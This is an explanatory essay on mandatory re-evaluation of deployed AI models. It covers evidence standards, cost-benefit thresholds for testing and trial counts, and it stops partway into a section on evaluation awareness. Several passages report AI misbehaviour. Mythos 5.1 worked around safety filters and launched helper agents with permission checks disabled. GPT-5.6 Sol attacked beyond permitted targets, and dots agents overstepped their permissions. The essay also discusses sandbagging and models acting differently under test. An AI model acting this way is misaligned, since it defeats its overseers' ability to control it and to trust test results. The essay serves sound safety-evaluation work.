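# Mandatory re-evaluation of deployed AI models on reasonable grounds for concern

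## Testing an AI model again after release

Re-evaluation means testing an AI model again after its developer has released it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers test their most capable models before release for dangerous abilities, including helping people break into computers and make biological weapons. After release, evidence from customers' use and outside research may suggest that a model is more dangerous than its developer concluded. A mandatory re-evaluation rule would require the developer to test the model again when that happens. The difficulty is deciding how strong the evidence must be and who should judge it.

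A deployed model is an AI model that people can use outside the developer's own testing, directly or inside a product. The developer, which EU law calls the provider, is the company that trains and releases the model. A mitigation is any measure that lowers a model's risk, such as further training, a filter on its answers or a limit on who may use it.

### What a developer knows on release day

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on the day the company released the model, reports dozens of results. In one test, Astra answered 322 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, and got credit for an answer only if it picked every true statement and no false ones. It scored 55.8%, compared with about 31% for a virologist at the 80th percentile. In another test, on faulty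 laboratory protocols, it scored 41%, below the expert baseline of 54%. OpenAI used results like these to place the model at the High level of its risk framework for biology and chemistry and at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and chose mitigations to match those levels.

Such scores depend on the set-up as well as the model. For longer tasks, testers run the model inside agent software (also called a "scaffold" or "harness"), a program that passes it the task, lets it run commands, keeps its notes and decides when to stop. They also cap the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, because tokens cost money. Trying to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation. OpenAI tried several elicitation methods on Astra but still describes its results as a lower bound, since longer runs, further training or different agent software could bring out more.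 Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that later users may have more computing power, more attempts and better tools than the testers had. They add that an evaluation measures capability and cannot by itself show how much risk a model poses.

A safety justification connects a model's test scores to the decision to release it. It states the developer's reasons, at release, for considering the model's risks acceptable. Its most formal version is the safety case, which the British nuclear industry adopted in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes the standard definition, a structured argument from evidence that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". For an AI model, the argument often rests on what the model cannot do. For example, a developer may argue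 that its model can be released because it failed at realistic intrusion tasks and so would be little help to an intruder.

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power keep a safety case up to date from first design to decommissioning. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases mostly defend a single release decision and rely on the developer's failure to find problems at that time. An early proposal, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), left for later research the question of when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment. Both the evaluation and the safety case therefore currently describe one version of a model, with one set of tools, on one date.

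### Five ways the justification can fail

A model may need testing again after release if the developer changes it, or if it gains tools, better agent software or more computing power at run time. It may also need testing again if people start using it differently, an incident occurs, or better tests show that the first ones were weak.

Changes to the model are the simplest case, because the developer makes them and knows about them first. When OpenAI released updated versions of its GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna models in August 2026, it assessed them under its risk framework, rated both High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and applied the safeguards it had already built for GPT-5.6.

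A model can become more capable without retraining if it is given more computing power when it is used. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures a model's cyber skill by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model had a horizon of around 40 minutes when testers allowed it 2.5 million tokens per task, and around 4 hours when they allowed 50 million. For the strongest models, the same increase raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. A developer that capped its tests at 2.5 million tokens could have reported the lower figure in good faith.

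The extra computing is also cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security-testing firm Irregular, a run capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Around 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. However, these are narrow exercises in which the model attacks a prepared target to recover a hidden string, and a longer horizon on them does not translate directly into an ability to break into real companies.

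The effect also does not appear everywhere. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) reran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five public benchmarks, with far larger inference budgets than testers usually allow.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
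| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems and varied considerably between models. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro was small because its usual budget was already generous and left little room for improvement. HealthBench scores, however, barely rose even with a budget about 600 times larger. AISI interprets these results to mean that extra computing helps where a model can check its own work, by running code or trying an exploit. Computer intrusion would then be one of the areas where release-day scores become most outdated. Even there, the gain depends on the model. In *Improving Methodologies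 for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one anonymised model gained almost nothing on a set of security tasks from a budget of 5 million tokens, and its progress had slowed sharply after 150,000.

Better agent software can have as large an effect. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, collects results in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved from 33.6% to 53.6% of software problems, depending on the agent software around it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), Qian, Zhao and colleagues had stronger models write software around a small one, GPT-5.4-mini, which raised its average score on four tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs from 0.49 to 0.91. Much of that gain came from handing the reasoning to ordinary code fitted to those tests, so it is weak evidence of what the small model could do elsewhere. A tester who wants to predict the next attack has to know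 whether the model or the code around it did the work, even though the victim of an attack would not care.

These software gains may shrink. The survey's scores for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) hypothesises that training on agent tasks now supplies much of what specialised software used to add. Gains from extra computing seem to be growing, since AISI found that newer models gain more from it than older ones did. On this evidence, a token cap is the more likely cause of a badly outdated score for a new model, though clever software still matters.

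Changes in how a model is used are harder to measure. A safety justification contains assumptions about people as well as about the model, such as how often attackers will try a given scheme, how much skill each step takes, and how well the defences work. Ziosi and colleagues note that many harms emerge only once companies have built a model into their applications and deployed them at scale. A developer may have judged a chat assistant safe partly because a person reads each answer before acting on it. If a customer then connects the same model to a payment system and lets it act alone, that reason no longer applies, and the developer may not know that the use has changed.

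An incident bears more directly on the justification. If someone uses the model to do serious harm, either something the developer thought unlikely has happened or a mitigation it relied on has failed. One event shows that the harm is possible but provides very little evidence about how often to expect it.

Better tests can show that the justification was weaker than it looked from the start, even if neither the model nor the world has changed. METR (2026), a research organisation that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026 and measured 14 existing models again. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while its estimates for two old versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. These estimates are the task lengths at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, so they are not comparable with AISI's figures. The first GPT-5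 estimate had an uncertainty range of 68 to 281 minutes, which includes the new estimate, and METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance. The 55% increase for GPT-5 is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. The GPT-4 results show that re-evaluation can also lower an estimate of what a model can do.

### Three triggers

A trigger is an event or evidence that makes re-evaluation mandatory. Rules can use three triggers: a set date, a deliberate change to the model by its developer, and new evidence about an unchanged model.

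Rules that require re-evaluation on fixed dates are easy to write and enforce. The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers of the most capable models to update their reports at least every six months, with exceptions, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants could not agree how often developers should revise their risk estimates, but mostly agreed that substantive changes in the evidence should prompt a revision and that fixed dates alone should not. A purely calendar-based cycle is too slow when the evidence changes quickly and wastes effort when little has changed.

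When a developer plans a change to a deployed model, it has a natural moment to test again before the change goes out, but someone still has to decide how much to retest. On September 29, 2026, 26 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI put the same model into "dots", always-on agents that have their own cloud computer and work unprompted across email and chat. It reran a number of behavioural tests in the new set-up and wrote some new ones. In one of these, the agent had to keep track of what it was allowed to do over a chain of tasks. OpenAI flagged it for overstepping in 8.6% of runs with five intervening tasks and 19.7% with ten, though none of the cases were severe. For biological and cyber capability, however, the appendix on dots only refers back to Astra's original results. A rerun could hardly have changed the cybersecurity classification, because Astra was already rated Critical. In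 biology it was rated one level lower, and OpenAI's own warning about different agent software applied.

New evidence about an unchanged model is the hard case and the main subject from here on. The developer has no launch to delay, and customers already depend on the model. Outsiders often hold the evidence, their work varies in quality, and the developer has a commercial reason to doubt it. Sometimes no new finding or other event prompts the concern. AISI observes that as token prices fall, more people can afford larger token budgets, so a capability that was once too expensive to worry about may become affordable within months.

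### An invented example, and the parts of a rule

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a model called Tern in March. Its evaluation used ordinary agent software and a modest token budget. Tern failed nearly all the intrusion tasks, and the developer concludes in its safety justification that the model is no real help to computer intruders. In September, an outside research group reports that Tern, when run in new agent software the group wrote, breaks into practice networks it could not enter before. The developer has not changed Tern since March, and nobody has reported a real attack.

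The case is plausible. *CyberEvolver* (2026) describes agent software that rewrites itself after each failed attempt at a security task. When the original software tried each task 16 times, its results improved little after the fourth try. The self-revising version beat the 16-try result by 13.6% across four benchmarks and used fewer tokens. It also solved a problem that only 4.1% of 1,096 human teams had solved.

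What should happen to Tern depends on five parts of whatever rule applies.

1. Who owes the duty. The developer holds the model and the March results, the outside group holds the new software, and a company that sells a product built on Tern may hold neither.
2. The trigger. Someone has to say whether one report from one group is enough, or whether another team must first reproduce it.
3. The test. Repeating the March evaluation would probably just reproduce the March result, so the new test has to use the group's software or something equally strong. Testers also have to allow for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is in a test, which may change how it behaves.
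4. The deadline. Intruders can read the September report too, so delay has a cost, but a rushed test may miss what the group found.
5. The consequence. If the new test bears the group out, the developer might add filters, restrict access or withdraw Tern. The rule also has to provide for a developer that refuses to run the test, and for a result that settles nothing.

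## What counts as reasonable grounds

Reasonable grounds for re-evaluating a model are facts that would lead a sensible, informed person to think the model may well be more dangerous than its developer concluded at release. They fall short of proof. The September report on Tern, for example, contradicts the developer's stated reason for releasing the model, though it does not show that the model would succeed against a real company.

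A rule therefore has to specify what the evidence must be about as well as how strong it must be. Evidence that one of the developer's reasons for release may be wrong is a better trigger for re-evaluation than evidence that the model is dangerous, because danger is hard to show without first testing the model. Showing that a reason may be wrong is much easier, and outsiders can do it themselves if the developer has published its safety justification.

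### Where the standard sits

Courts use several standards of evidence, and they ask for more when the consequences are more serious.

| Standard | What it takes | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Hunch | Instinct, with no facts that others can check | None |
| Reasonable suspicion | Some checkable facts suggesting that a thing may be so | A brief police stop |
| Probable cause, or reasonable grounds to believe | Credible information that gives an objective basis for belief | An arrest or a search warrant |
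| Balance of probabilities | More likely than not | A civil lawsuit |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No sensible doubt left | A criminal conviction |

Only the balance of probabilities has an obvious number, which is anything above 50%. Canadian courts have described the lower standards. In the deportation case *Mugesera* (2005), the Supreme Court of Canada held that "reasonable grounds to believe" requires more than mere suspicion but less than the balance of probabilities, according to a speaker at a parliamentary committee recorded on openparliament.ca. A Yukon judgment in Alexi's *What is the standard of proof required for "reasonable grounds"* adds that the belief needs an objective basis in "compelling and credible information". "Reasonable grounds to suspect" is a lower standard, but it still requires provable facts, and an experienced officer's intuition is not enough, according to another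 statement on openparliament.ca.

Even specialists confuse these standards. A witness told Canadian parliamentarians that reasonable grounds means "more probable than not" (openparliament.ca, 2007), which contradicts *Mugesera*. A law that said only "reasonable grounds" would risk the same confusion, so its drafters should state whether the developer must have grounds to suspect or grounds to believe.

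Thinking that something "may well be so" requires more than a hunch but does not require belief. The standard for re-evaluation is therefore reasonable suspicion or slightly above it, but below probable cause. Courts apply a similarly low standard for inquiring into a defendant's competence.

### What the developer believed and what it should have believed

Tern's developer may sincerely think the September report is wrong. That would excuse it from testing only if the rule depends on what the developer actually believes, rather than on what the evidence would justify believing.

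The UK Supreme Court faced this choice in *R v Sally Lane and John Letts (AB and CD)* (2018). Prosecutors accused two people of sending money abroad that might support terrorism, under a law that applies to anyone with "reasonable cause to suspect" such a use. The defendants argued that prosecutors had to prove they actually suspected this. UKSC Blog's *R v Sally Lane and John Letts (AB and CD)* explains that the court disagreed, holding it was enough that the information they had would give a reasonable person cause to suspect.

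An objective test suits re-evaluation because the people who first judge the evidence work for a company that earns money from the model. It also protects the developer, who did nothing wrong if a sensible reader would have dismissed the evidence as thin, even if the model later turns out to be dangerous. The sensible reader needs to know something about AI testing, because a layperson might panic over a screenshot of an alarming answer and miss the importance of a twentyfold increase in the token budget.

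### Four hard cases

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a user posts one for Tern and it goes viral. A careful safety justification already allows for some successful jailbreaks, so one more changes little by itself. The developer should check whether the prompt works repeatedly and for other harmful requests, and whether the answers would help an attacker or only look alarming. A million views mean that more people can use the jailbreak, so if it is real, the potential harm is greater and the developer has less time, but they don't make it more likely that the model is dangerous. One viral jailbreak justifies a quick check, and a full re-evaluation only if that check shows that a mitigation the developer relied on has failed.

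Next, suppose a regulator receives an unsigned message from someone who claims to work for Tern's developer. The message alleges that the company's testers got much better intrusion results than it published. Police have long dealt with such tips. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller had told Miami-Dade police that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers searched him and found one. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the tip alone did not justify the search.

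The result can differ when police can check part of the tip. In its brief in *Florida v. J.L.*, the U.S. Department of Justice cited *Alabama v. White*, an earlier case in which the Court accepted a tip from a caller who had correctly predicted a suspect's movements. The Department also argued that judges should consider how serious and immediate the threat is.

An anonymous warning about Tern should therefore count as reasonable grounds if it contains details that an insider would know and the regulator can check, such as the date and score of a test run. The regulator can easily check them by asking the developer for its logs, which is far less intrusive than searching someone in the street. A message containing only the claim "Tern is dangerous" gives the regulator nothing to check. The search of J.L. was unlawful even though he had a gun, because the officers needed good grounds before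 they searched him. By the same reasoning, a regulator's well-founded request for a test is still justified if the test finds nothing.

In the third case, another company finds that its own model, about as capable as Tern, can break into practice networks with the new agent software. American manufacturers already have to consider this kind of evidence. Risk Management Magazine's *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting* (2026) lists "information from other companies", along with expert reports and scientific studies, among the things a firm should consider when deciding whether a product poses an unreasonable risk.

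The relevance of the rival's result to Tern depends on why the rival's model succeeded. Tern will probably improve too if the success came mainly from the agent software, but it may not if the rival had trained its model on intrusion exercises. Models also differ in how much they gain from the same help, as with the anonymised model that hardly benefited from a larger token budget. The sensible first step is to try the rival's method on Tern, which is much cheaper than a full re-evaluation, but the developer needs the details of the method and the rival has little reason to share them.

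The strongest of the four cases is an outside study that a second, independent team has replicated. If that team gets the same result from Tern on its own practice networks, the evidence easily meets the standard of reasonable suspicion and probably reaches probable cause. Replication makes a mistake by one laboratory much less likely, but both studies may still share a weakness, such as practice networks that are easier to enter than real ones.

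It is less obvious whether a rule should wait for the replication before requiring a test. That depends on how much a test costs and how much harm could happen in the meantime.

### When a test is worth its cost

Doctors who suspect a disease face a similar choice between doing nothing, ordering a test, and starting treatment immediately. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) showed that two probabilities separate these options. The doctor should do nothing if the disease is less likely than the lower threshold, and treat without testing if it is more likely than the upper one. A test is useful only between the two, where its result can change what the doctor does. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) derives both thresholds from the benefits and harms of treatment and the accuracy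 of the test. The version for AI models below also includes the cost of the test.

Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, H the harm if a dangerous model stays in use, W the cost of withdrawing a model, and C the cost of the test. The test catches a share s of dangerous models and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones. The developer withdraws the model if the test flags it and otherwise keeps it, and withdrawal prevents all the harm. The expected cost of each option is then:

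- Keep the model: pH
- Withdraw it now: W
- Test it first: C + p[sW + (1 − s)H] + (1 − p)fW

The expression for testing adds up the test itself, the cost if the model is dangerous (W if the test catches it, H if it does not), and the cost of withdrawing a safe model by mistake. Testing is cheaper than keeping the model when p is above

(C + fW) / (s(H − W) + fW)

and cheaper than immediate withdrawal when p is below

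((1 − f)W − C) / ((1 − f)W + (1 − s)(H − W)).

As an example, take H = 1000, W = 50, C = 2 and f = 0.1, in any unit of money. Without a test, the developer should withdraw the model if p is above W/H, or 5%. With a test that catches 70% of dangerous models, the developer should keep the model without testing it if p is below the lower threshold of 7/670, or about 1.0%, and withdraw it without waiting for a test if p is above the upper threshold of 43/330, or about 13.0%. Between the two, it should test the model. At a p of 3%, for instance, testing has an expected cost of about 17, compared with 30 for keeping the model and 50 for withdrawing it.

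If the test catches only 30% of dangerous models, the range narrows to between about 2.4% and 6.1%. Real detection rates could be that low, partly because a model may recognise that it is in a test. A worse test also means the developer should withdraw the model without testing at a lower p. Suppose p is 10%. A clean result from the 70% test reduces it to 3.6%, below the 5% break-even point, so the developer can keep the model. A clean result from the 30% test reduces it only to 8.0%, so the developer should withdraw the model whatever the result, and the test would be a waste of money.

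Both ranges are far below 50%. On these numbers, if a test were required only once the model was more likely than not to be dangerous, it would come long after the developer should have withdrawn the model.

Waiting for replication can cause the same problem. Suppose that Tern had a 1% chance of being dangerous before September, and that the outside report was five times as likely to appear if Tern was dangerous as if it was safe. The report raises the chance to about 4.8%, which is high enough to justify even the weaker test. An equally strong and independent replication raises it to about 20%, by which point the developer should already have withdrawn Tern. One credible study should therefore be enough to require a test. These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the harm is 20 times as large as the loss from withdrawing Tern.

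The bar can also be too low. If p is only 0.5%, testing has an expected loss of about 8.7, compared with 5 for leaving the model alone. More than half of the loss from testing comes from the risk of withdrawing a safe model by mistake. Without some requirement for checkable facts, competitors or pranksters could force repeated, pointless tests.

### What the calculation leaves out

The thresholds move a lot when the assumptions change. Each row below changes one thing from the example with the 70% test.

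| Assumption | Testing pays from | Testing pays up to |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.0% | 13.0% |
| Harm is ten times larger (H = 10,000) | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| A tenth of the harm happens during the test | 1.2% | 10.8% |
| Testers can adjust the pass mark | 0.6% | 25.4% |

The most serious problem is that nobody can estimate p or H precisely for a real model. Two analysts could agree that p is 3% but disagree tenfold about H, so that one would recommend a test and the other immediate withdrawal. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* extends the medical method to uncertain probabilities, benefits and harms, and to several tests in a row. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose software that would continually update a probabilistic estimate of a deployed system's risk. The software would learn mainly from the system's own interactions, so it could easily miss an outside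 study like the one on Tern.

People may also reject a calculated threshold even when they accept its inputs. De Rooij and colleagues report that doctors' intuitive threshold for treating tuberculosis is 20% to 50%, while calculations for a common form of the disease give about 2% to 3%. This may be because doctors feel worse about harm from an unnecessary treatment than about harm from a disease they left untreated, but the evidence is mixed. Including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9% in a study of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, but slightly lowered it in a study of 242 in South Asia. An AI company might have the same bias, since its customers would notice a needless withdrawal immediately.

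The formulas also treat s and f as fixed, although an evaluation usually produces a score and testers choose the threshold that counts as a sign of danger. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that treating them as fixed understates the range of probabilities of danger over which testing is worthwhile. When danger is unlikely, testers should set a strict threshold that rarely flags a safe model, and when it is more likely, they should set one that misses fewer dangerous models. The last row of the table assumes that a strict threshold gives s = 0.5 and f = 0.02, and a sensitive one gives s = 0.9 and f = 0.3.

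The calculation allows only two final outcomes, keeping the model or withdrawing it. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* makes the same simplification for patients, who either have a disease or do not, and whom a doctor either treats or does not. A developer has more choices, such as limiting Tern's intrusion features to vetted customers. Suppose this would cost 10 and prevent 60% of the harm. At a p of 3%, the expected cost would be 22, which is worse than the 17 for the good test but better than the 28 for the weak one. The developer could also restrict access while running the test, which would reduce the harm before the result arrives.

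None of these changes brings the lower threshold anywhere near the balance of probabilities. They do suggest that a rule should require less evidence when the possible harm is greater, as the Department of Justice argued about anonymous tips.

### The incentive not to look

The calculation includes everyone's costs, but a developer mainly considers its own. Suppose it bears the full cost of withdrawing a model but only a tenth of the harm, and victims bear the rest. H is then 100 for the developer, and testing is its best option only when p is between 17.5% and 71.7%. At a p of 15%, immediate withdrawal is best for society, but selling the model untested is best for the developer.

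A trigger that depends on the developer's knowledge can make this worse. A company that finds evidence of danger has to run a test and perhaps withdraw a profitable product, but it can avoid this duty by never looking. Avoiding knowledge in order to avoid its consequences is called wilful ignorance. The objective test from *Lane and Letts* helps only partly, because it applies to information a person already has, and a developer that collects no misuse reports and reads no outside research will have very little.

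Under the *Imputed knowledge* section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, the Consumer Product Safety Commission assumes that a firm knows what it would have learned by handling complaints with due care, including anything a reasonably prompt investigation would have uncovered. The firm also counts as having information once an employee who can reasonably be expected to understand its importance receives it. If the same rule applied to AI, a developer could not plead ignorance because a worrying test result had never reached its executives.

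Imputed knowledge works best where an industry already has clear standards for careful monitoring. Otherwise, the developer and the regulator will argue after an incident about what the developer should have noticed. A duty to monitor settles more of this in advance. It could require the developer to keep records of serious misuse, give outsiders a way to report problems, and regularly check for new agent software and research that affect its safety justification. The trigger would then depend on evidence the developer already had to collect.

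### Monitoring today, and ETSI's triggers

Such a duty would be hard to write today because monitoring methods are immature. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) gathered evidence from three workshops in April and May 2025 and from 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology report (NIST AI 800-4). They found broad agreement that developers and deployers should monitor AI systems after release, but few trusted standards for doing it. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, or what the plan was once someone detected an anomaly. Some wanted companies to set thresholds in advance that would prompt a review or corrective action. The report lists what should trigger a re-evaluation and when re-evaluation should stop as open questions.

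Rao and colleagues also found that information often fails to reach the people who need it. A developer may not know how customers use its model unless the companies that build products on it report back, and privacy promises can prevent that. Participants saw little incentive to report incidents and complained that incident tracking depends heavily on news coverage. A trigger that relied on public incident databases would therefore miss harms that journalists did not cover. Outside evaluations are often one-off, so a group that found a problem may not be there to check the fix.

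The report collects opinions and published claims, and does not measure how many companies monitor their models or how well. Its evidence is about 18 months old, and practice at the leading developers may have improved since. Gauci (2026) notes in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* that the EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, even though many of the methods they would need are still under development.

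The European standards body ETSI has published one detailed way to define triggers. Its *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), also known as TS 104 008, describes how to check repeatedly whether an AI system still meets its requirements. The AI Act does not require this method. ETSI divides triggers into proactive ones, such as scheduled reviews and system updates, and reactive ones, such as a drop in performance, a security anomaly or a significant change in the system's input data. Every deployment of a new model also starts an assessment. The provider chooses the measurements and their limits beforehand, and software automatically compares the results with those limits.

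ETSI illustrates this with a hypothetical system that forecasts demand for an online shop. Its provider measures how far current sales data have drifted from the training data, and sets a limit of 0.20 on a standard index. The index reaches 0.27 and stays above the limit for three days. The system's status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)", and the provider gets eight days to retrain the model on recent data. Because the provider chose the limit in advance, nobody has to argue about whether the evidence is strong enough.

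This works well for problems that the provider expected and can measure from inside its own system. It would probably miss the problem with Tern, because the evidence comes from someone else's laboratory and the provider's own measurements may not change. ETSI gives its reactive triggers only as examples, so a provider could add one for credible outside research that contradicts its safety justification, but a provider that would rather not test again has little reason to do so. ETSI's third-party option partly solves this, since an independent auditor can review the provider's chosen measurements and limits before monitoring begins.

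## What a second evaluation can show

If Tern's developer reran its March tests and got the same score, the result would not show whether Tern is unable to break into networks or can do so only with better software than the developer used. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes the same problem in AI systems that judge people, such as job applicants. If two explanations predict the same observations, more observations of the same kind cannot settle which is right. Testers therefore have to design the re-evaluation around the specific concern.

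### Designing the test

The testers should first write down the property they suspect, in terms specific enough to test, such as "Tern can enter a practice network without human help, using the outside group's software and 50 million tokens per attempt" rather than "Tern is dangerous." They should also decide in advance which scores would overturn the safety justification, because otherwise a developer can always conclude that the latest score is not quite high enough. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November 2026 models by the blogger thezvi, asks which biology and cybersecurity results would have changed the company's conclusions.

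The next choice is which configuration of Tern to test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) lists what testers should specify, including the model's version, any further training for a particular purpose, its settings, its tools and its token budget. A difference in any of these can change the score.

The result of a second evaluation also depends on whether the model is tested with its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes two forms of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser ones and is for vetted customers. Testing Tern without its filters would show what the model can do, and testing it with them would show what an ordinary customer could get out of it. The March justification relied on Tern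 lacking the capability, so the unfiltered test matters more here.

Testers do not always get the version that customers use. According to thezvi, METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. A tester who received a weaker version would underestimate the released model, which is a more dangerous mistake than overestimating it.

Next, to elicit what the model can do, the testers should run the group's software and raise the token budget until more tokens stop helping. They also have to account for refusals, because a model that declines a task may still be able to do it. Anthropic runs some of its biology tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards. OpenAI instead counts refusals as successes in its biology tests, which gives a cautious upper bound, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the model's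 system card on the forum LessWrong. The reviewer suspects that this adjustment produced most of the few large gains in Astra's biology scores. Suppose Tern solves 5 of 100 tasks and refuses 20, for an upper bound of 25%. If a later version solves 5 and refuses 40, the bound rises to 45% even though the model has become no more capable.

To compare the result with March, the testers should run the old and new software on the same version of Tern and the same tasks. The run with the old software repeats the March test as a control. If Tern gets its March score again with the old software and a higher score with the new, the software explains the difference. The testers also need enough tasks. Suppose Tern solves 2 of 50 with the old software and 9 of 50 with the new. Even if the software made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 5% of the time, so a careful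 tester would want more runs before drawing a conclusion.

OpenAI has built a test around a specific concern and applied it to an older model. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it wrote an evaluation of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time and the newer Astra 0%. Sol ran without the safeguards it has in normal use, so the 48% does not measure how often customers would see this.

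A second team should then repeat the test, preferably on its own practice networks. Its report should give the number of trials and a range for each estimate, because an inconclusive result can look conclusive when reported as a single number. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated that its AI research was progressing 1.88 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.62 to 2.28. The estimate was just under a threshold of 2 in its safety policy. Whoever orders a re-evaluation should decide beforehand what happens if the range includes the threshold, because a developer will prefer to treat such a result as a pass.

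### Abilities and tendencies

The test of Tern measures capability, meaning what the model can do when it tries, while OpenAI's test after the Hugging Face incident measures propensity, meaning what a model does when it has a choice.

A single success proves a capability, so if Tern breaks into one realistic network, failing on a hundred others does not change the finding. Failure is weaker proof that a capability is missing, but still decent evidence if the testers gave the model good tools and told it to do its best. The main worry is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. Anthropic looked for it in 500 transcripts of biology tests and 300 of cybersecurity tests, and a grading model rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. That is reassuring if the grader can recognise sandbagging.

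A pass on a tendency test is weaker evidence, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will also pass. A tendency is also a rate across all the situations that customers create, and testers can sample only a few of them. OpenAI later added to Astra's system card that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### How many clean trials are enough

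Suppose users suspect that Tern, when used as a coding assistant, deletes files without permission once in 10,000 uses. At a million uses a day, that would mean about 100 incidents daily. If each trial independently has the same chance r of showing the behaviour, the chance that none of n trials shows it is (1 − r)ⁿ.

If r is 1 in 10,000, then 1,000 trials would miss the problem about 90% of the time, since 0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.90. To say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the testers need enough clean trials that a model with that rate would pass them all only 5% of the time. Solving 0.9999ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = 29,956, or about 30,000. In general, the 95% upper limit on the rate after n clean trials is about 3/n.

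The table gives rough costs for two kinds of trial. In the short one, Tern reads 20,000 tokens and writes 5,000. This costs $0.36 at the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which are $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. The long one costs $10, the average for AISI's intrusion runs capped at 50 million tokens.

| Rate to rule out | Chance that 1,000 trials miss it | Clean trials needed | Cost, short trials | Cost, long trials |
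|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | under 0.01% | 300 | $108 | $3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 | $1,080 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 | $10,800 | $300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 300,000 | $108,000 | $3 million |

If Tern deletes files just once in 30,000 trials, the testers can only say that the deletion rate is below about 1 in 6,300.

Testers need far fewer trials if they have a good guess about when the behaviour happens. Suppose Tern deletes files only when the disk is full, and the disk is full in 1 of every 1,000 uses. An overall deletion rate of 1 in 10,000 is then a rate of 1 in 10 with a full disk, which the testers can rule out with 29 clean trials. An outside report often supplies such a guess, which is another reason to design the test around the report. If the guess is wrong, though, the testers learn nothing about other causes from 29 clean trials with a full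 disk.

Developers' broad audits also use scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic has one AI model probe another in about 4,100 sessions, based on about 2,100 scenarios. If these sessions were ordinary uses, there would be about a 66% chance that none of them showed a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10,000 uses. Provocation should make the behaviour more likely to appear, but nobody can convert the resulting scores into a rate for real use. Anthropic describes the scores as useful mainly for comparing models. It also lists blind spots, including very long tasks, groups of models working together and languages other than English.

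For rare tendencies, monitoring real use may work better than testing. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it caught the model working around safety filters and, very rarely, starting helper agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the outputs it monitored, so a test of a few thousand ordinary tasks would probably have missed them.

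### When the model recognises the test

All of these calculations assume that the model behaves in a trial as it would in real use. Evaluation awareness can make that assumption false. Researchers have measured it by asking models whether a conversation is a test and by counting how often models raise the suspicion unprompted.

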